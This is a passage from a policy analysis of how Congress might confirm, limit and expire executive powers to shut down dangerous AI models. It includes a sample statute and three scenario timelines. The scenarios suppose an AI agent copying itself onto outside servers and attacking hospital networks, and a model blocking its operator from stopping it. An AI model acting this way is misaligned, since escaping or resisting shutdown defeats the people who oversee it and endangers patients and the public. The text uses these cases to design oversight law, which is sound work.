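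The French model needs the least adaptation. Its extension is already an ordinary law passed by two chambers, and only the 12-day limit would have to change. But it would not allow a refusal as fast as South Korea's, where members ended martial law the same night. American opponents of a shutdown would have to wait for the powers to expire, unless the President agreed to end them sooner. To get close to an overnight refusal, Congress would have to make the first period very short, perhaps 48 hours for the most drastic orders. Whenever the danger was real, it would then have to vote within those 48 hours to extend the powers, and its ordinary procedure takes about a week.

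## Drafting a combined procedure and testing it on three emergencies

A confirmation procedure has to cover what happens after the first vote, because an emergency can continue past that vote. Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, proposed a well-known answer after the September 11 attacks.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) would let the executive act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, and for at most two weeks if it is not. The emergency then ends unless the legislature approves it, and later extensions need larger and larger majorities. Ackerman was writing about terrorism, and the main power he had in mind was detaining suspects without the usual evidence. The table applies the percentages he set for these majorities to Congress, assuming every member votes.

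| Stage | Majority needed | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks in a recess | None | – | – |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 218 | 51 |
| Next two months | 60 percent | 261 | 60 |
| Next two months | 70 percent | 305 | 70 |
| Every two months after that | 80 percent | 348 | 80 |

Frequent votes make everyone ask again whether the state of emergency is necessary. The required majority rises partly because detention does more harm the longer it lasts. A governing party can also exploit an emergency to win elections, and the higher thresholds let its opponents stop that. A President who will soon need their votes has a reason to use his powers gently. Members afraid of looking weak can vote yes at first and no a few months later, pointing to their earlier votes as proof that they took the danger seriously.

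Opponents need information to use this veto well. Ackerman would give them a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to every document. In the United States, he counts the party that does not hold the presidency as the opposition, even if it controls Congress.

The law professor Cole (2004) objected in *The Priority of Morality* that 21 percent of members could eventually end the powers while 79 percent thought the danger continued. Ackerman worried about panic, but Cole noted that people can also deny a threat. Denial seems even more likely with AI, because most people cannot see the danger for themselves and a company with a valuable model can spend heavily on persuading 21 senators. Under Ackerman's proposal, a simple majority could repeal the whole framework, which partly answers the objection. He expected members to hesitate before destroying a law that Congress had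 passed in calmer times.

Cole also predicted that Presidents would ignore the framework and use older powers. In 2001 Congress created a new power to detain foreign terrorism suspects, with court review. More than two years later the Attorney General had never used it, although he had detained over 5,000 foreign nationals under older laws. Ackerman (2004), in *This Is Not a War*, agreed that this was a serious problem. He proposed cutting back the older powers until they gave the President significantly less than the new law did.

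Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, thought the votes might become a "fairly empty political exercise". Ackerman replied that Congress can neglect its reviews under the National Emergencies Act because the President keeps his powers anyway, but that if the powers lapsed without a vote, the President would demand one. This argument is the most convincing part of his case, and it does not depend on the rising percentages.

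Vermeule (2006) argued in *Self-Defeating Proposals* that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his own prescription. If fear makes politicians grant too much power after every attack, it is hard to see why they would pass a law restraining themselves, or keep it after the next attack. Ackerman had already conceded that Congress might make a mess of the law, and he wanted members to write it during a calm period. Drafters of an AI statute face a similar difficulty, since a Congress that has passed no emergency law for AI would have to pass a careful one.

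The larger majorities are also legally doubtful, and Ackerman defended them only on narrow grounds. The Constitution lets Congress suspend habeas corpus only in a rebellion or invasion, and he argued that a higher threshold would help members respect that limit. But he opposed a House rule requiring 60 percent for tax increases. A power to shut down AI models would rest on Congress's ordinary authority over commerce, so his argument would not apply to it. An AI statute can therefore copy his short periods and automatic expiry but should leave out his larger majorities.

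### An example statute

The statute below is this text's own illustration, and no member of Congress has introduced it.

1. **Trigger.** The Secretary of Homeland Security may act if an AI model is running on computers without their owners' permission, or is preventing its operator from stopping it. He must also find that it is likely to cause deaths or at least $1 billion in losses before Congress could vote. If a model has only passed a danger threshold on a test the department set in advance, he may order a hold, which bars its release and its use in building other models.
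2. **Orders.** He may slow, restrict or shut down a model, and he may order hosting companies to stop copies of it. He may delete stray copies if he preserves one.
3. **Expiry.** Every order ends seven days after he signs the first one.
4. **Notice.** He sends Congress the order within six hours and the evidence within 48. If he misses the deadline for evidence, the order ends. If an outside evaluator reports that the trigger has been met, he must answer in writing within a day and send Congress a copy.
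5. **Vote.** Members vote on two joint resolutions with fixed texts. A limits resolution continues a hold or other mild restrictions for 30 days, and a shutdown resolution continues a shutdown for 30 days. Both leave committee automatically after 72 hours. Each chamber debates for at most ten hours and votes by simple majority, but no sooner than 24 hours after the evidence arrives. The second chamber votes on the text the first has passed. Another 30 days requires another vote.
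6. **Repeat orders.** Without a vote, the Secretary may restrict a model and its later versions for at most seven days in any 90. He gets two more days if he documents a different danger.
7. **Irreversible measures.** Destroying the last copy of a model, or seizing a company, requires a separate joint resolution beforehand.
8. **Older powers.** Officials may not use any other federal emergency or export power to restrict a model because it is dangerous. Courts may still issue injunctions under ordinary law.

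Ackerman would allow an emergency only after a major attack, because he did not trust security services to judge a threat in advance. Justice Jackson had a similar worry in the steel seizure case, where he suspected that the framers feared emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies" (quoted in *Emergency Powers and Youngstown*, 2025). A trigger that requires deaths would be harder to abuse. But an escaped agent may not have hurt anyone while it is still easy to stop, so the example procedure requires only an escape or resistance to shutdown.

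The hold is harder to justify. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* recommends repealing emergency powers for situations where Congress can respond quickly enough itself. A jump in capability may leave months to act, so on that principle the Secretary should have no power over it. The example keeps the hold because a week-long hold does little damage, and Congress cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

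A longer first period would give members more time to study the evidence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests about 20 days for national emergencies in general. In 1975 Congress rejected an amendment that would have ended emergencies after 30 days unless both chambers extended them. Seven days leaves members little time, but a company can lose its largest customers in less than 20 days.

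The Secretary could brief only a few congressional leaders, which would protect details that might help someone copy the attack. In the example, all members receive the evidence and can read the sensitive parts in secure rooms. Ackerman would let the opposition-led committee decide how much to share more widely. The opposition would already lead the committee when it controls Congress, but if the President's party is in control, each chamber would have to adopt Ackerman's rule for itself.

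If Congress had to vote to disapprove an order rather than to approve it, the order would stay in force when Congress was late, but the President could veto the disapproval. Ordinary rules would let members amend the text, perhaps to add conditions for a restart, but the vote could easily take longer than the order lasts.

Ackerman also wanted a single vote on the whole package of powers, because he thought the public would lose track of who was responsible if there were many separate votes. The example has two votes because many members may accept that the danger is real and still consider a shutdown excessive. Voters should still be able to follow two recorded votes.

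His alternative to a limit on repeat orders is a voting threshold that falls over time. If an emergency lapsed at the 80 percent stage, a new one needs 80 percent at first, 70 percent two months later, and so on. This never fully blocks a response, but it depends on the larger majorities that Congress probably cannot impose by statute.

For irreversible measures, a judge could decide much faster than Congress, which would be attractive if somebody were about to steal the last copy of a dangerous model. The example procedure still requires a vote because the Secretary can first move the copy somewhere safer. Finally, leaving the older powers in place would cover dangers the drafters had missed, but it would also let an official choose whichever law had the fewest conditions, as Cole warned.

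### An agent spreads during the August recess

Suppose Congress leaves on 23 July 2027 and is due back on 7 September. On the morning of Tuesday 10 August, a developer finds that one of its agents has copied itself to servers at several hosting companies and is breaking into hospital networks.

| Date | Who may act | Vote needed | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10 August, noon | The Secretary orders the developer and hosting companies to stop the agent | None | Only the companies can stop it |
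| Tuesday, 6 p.m. | The Secretary sends Congress the order, and leaders or the President can call members back | None | The recess continues, and so does the seven-day limit |
| Thursday 12 August, noon | The Secretary sends the evidence | None | The order ends |
| Friday 13 to Sunday 15 August | The House, then the Senate | A majority of those voting, with 218 representatives and 51 senators present | The order runs until Tuesday |
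| Monday 16 August | The President signs | None | The order ends the next day |
| Tuesday 17 August, noon | The Secretary, if a resolution is law | None | All restrictions end |
| By Thursday 16 September, noon | Both chambers and the President | Another majority in each chamber | The extended restrictions end |

The procedure works well at the start, because the Secretary can act within hours and members have time to return before the order ends. If the leaders refuse to recall them, the President can. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* treats the President's constitutional power to summon Congress as a sign that Congress is meant to legislate in an emergency. Ackerman's two weeks would give members until 24 August, which would help if the agent had disrupted air travel. The two weeks would also give an official who disliked scrutiny a reason to wait for a recess.

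An American order does not apply to servers abroad. If the agent has copied itself to a hosting company in another country, the Secretary can only ask that country's government for help, and a vote in Congress does not change this.

Deadlock is the more serious failure. Suppose the House passes both resolutions but the Senate rejects both by 51 votes to 49, because the developer wrongly says it has fixed the fault. Every order then ends at noon on Tuesday, although the danger remains. The hosting companies will probably keep the copies off, because they don't want to run somebody else's agent on their machines. But the developer may restart the model, and the Secretary cannot stop it again on the same facts.

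The government could still ask a federal judge for an injunction, as the Justice Department has done to dismantle networks of hijacked computers. It would need to show that the developer was breaking an existing law, and restarting a dangerous model may not break one. Congress could cover that case by letting a judge extend the order once, for up to seven days, if the government proves that the danger continues. The President and congressional leaders would then feel less pressure to hold a vote in the first week, but a drafter who fears deadlock more than abuse should accept that.

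### A laboratory reports a jump in capability

On Monday 4 October 2027, with Congress in session, a laboratory reports that an unreleased model has passed the department's threshold for automated AI research. Some experts believe the model could soon improve itself with little human help. Other experts and the laboratory itself suspect the test questions leaked into the model's training data.

The model has not escaped or resisted shutdown, so the Secretary may order only a hold. He consults experts for two days and signs the hold at 9 a.m. on Wednesday 6 October. The evidence is due by 9 a.m. on Friday, and the earliest possible vote is 24 hours later. Monday is a federal holiday, so both chambers vote on Tuesday 12 October. They need to pass only the limits resolution, which requires a simple majority in each chamber and the President's signature. If it becomes law by 9 a.m. on Wednesday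 13 October, the hold continues until 12 November. If either chamber votes no, or holds no vote, the laboratory may release the model that morning.

Members will vote on a question the experts have not settled. The Secretary should send them the dissenting opinions along with his own, and outside testers could spend the week running fresh versions of the test. This might show that the original test had leaked, but not how fast the model could improve itself. Members would have to decide whether a month's delay is worse than releasing a dangerous model. Many would probably choose the delay, though a laboratory racing a foreign competitor would have a sympathetic argument against it.

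A no vote exposes a fault in the example statute. An official who acts early on uncertain evidence could lose his power to order a hold just when the evidence becomes strong. Suppose the hold lapses, the laboratory keeps the model private for now, and new tests in November prove the worried experts right. The Secretary has used his seven days and cannot order another hold until 4 January 2028. He cannot use the two extra days either, because they require a different danger and the tests only provide better evidence of the same one.

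Letting him start again whenever he has new evidence would bring back the problem of repeat orders. It would be safer to let him request a fast-track vote at any time, even when no order is in force. In November, Congress could then authorize a new hold within a few days, by simple majority.

Expiry also suits this case badly. Writing about surveillance and terrorist financing, Cole argued that some dangers need a lasting response and that a series of temporary powers is a poor way to provide one. A model that can do research in October will still be able to do it the next spring, but under Ackerman's percentages the hold would need 80 percent support by April or May and would probably end. Congress should use the first 30 days to write permanent rules for such models instead of planning to renew the hold every month.

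### A President who will not act

On Monday 1 March 2027, an outside evaluator tells the Secretary and Congress that a widely used model is preventing its operator from stopping it. The President thinks the warning is a hoax and tells the Secretary to do nothing. On Tuesday the Secretary answers in writing that there is no emergency.

The example statute says that the President "may" act, so nobody can make him. The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* describes the President's discretion under the National Emergencies Act as near-total, and this statute leaves him nearly as much. If he doesn't act, there is no order to expire or finding to confirm, and Congress can stop the model only by passing a new law, which he will probably veto. The dates below assume that the House acts at once and that the bill reaches the Senate's calendar without delay.

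| Date | Who may act | Votes needed | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March | The Secretary, who refuses | None | The model keeps running |
| Wednesday 3 March | The House passes a bill suspending such models | 218, if all vote | The model keeps running |
| Tuesday 9 March | The Senate passes it after two rounds of cloture | 60 to end debate each time, then a simple majority | The same |
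| By Saturday 20 March | The President signs or vetoes it | None | It becomes law without his signature |
| Monday 22 March | Both chambers vote to override a veto | 290 and 67, if all vote | The veto stands |

Even with a large majority in favour, the law arrives three weeks after the warning. Congress could extend the fast-track procedure to such bills. The Senate could then pass the bill by simple majority on Thursday 4 March, and the override vote could come on Wednesday 17 March. That saves only five days, and supporters still need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. The lower Senate threshold would mainly help politically, since a bill with 52 votes would reach the President, who would have to defend his veto.

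Supporters could attach the suspension to a spending bill that the President needs, but the next one might be months away. Meanwhile, committees can publish the warning and question the developer's executives under oath. The best hope in this case is probably that the developer will choose to shut the model down.

Ackerman's framework does not help here because it assumes an executive that wants emergency powers. The German idea of a deemed finding is more useful, because the developer's duty to suspend the model would not depend on the Secretary. Weitzman (2021), in *Back to Good*, argues that any emergency powers belong to Congress, which may choose whether to delegate them to the President. On that view, Congress can impose the duty on companies directly.

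Somebody other than the President would have to enforce the duty. A Justice Department that shares his view of the danger might never bring a case, so the statute should let state attorneys general and injured businesses sue. A developer would still be the first to judge whether its own model had escaped, and it might judge in its own favor. The larger obstacle is that Congress has to enact the duty before the emergency, and a President who regards AI danger as a hoax can veto that law too. The third case may therefore have no legal solution until he changes his mind, two-thirds of both chambers vote to override him, or he leaves office.

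### A checklist for judging any bill

*Clarity Before Crisis* (Menon, 2026) proposes that emergency laws for finance define factual triggers, limit the tools officials may use, and require transparency from the moment officials act. A second article from the Cato Institute proposes adding expiry dates and requiring the President to explain why the trigger has been met. Both sets of advice apply equally well to AI, and the three cases raise further questions.

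1. What fact triggers the power, and could someone outside the government check it?
2. Does the bill name every action an official may order, including mild ones?
3. At what hour does an order end if nobody does anything?
4. When does Congress receive the evidence, and what happens if it is late?
5. Can both chambers vote, and the President sign, before the order ends, even during a recess?
6. Can members approve a mild restriction but refuse a shutdown?
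7. Could an official avoid the limits by issuing a new order or using an older law?
8. Which orders could no later vote reverse, and who must approve them first?
9. Who can act if the danger is real and Congress is deadlocked?
10. Who can act if the President refuses, and who would enforce the law against his wishes?
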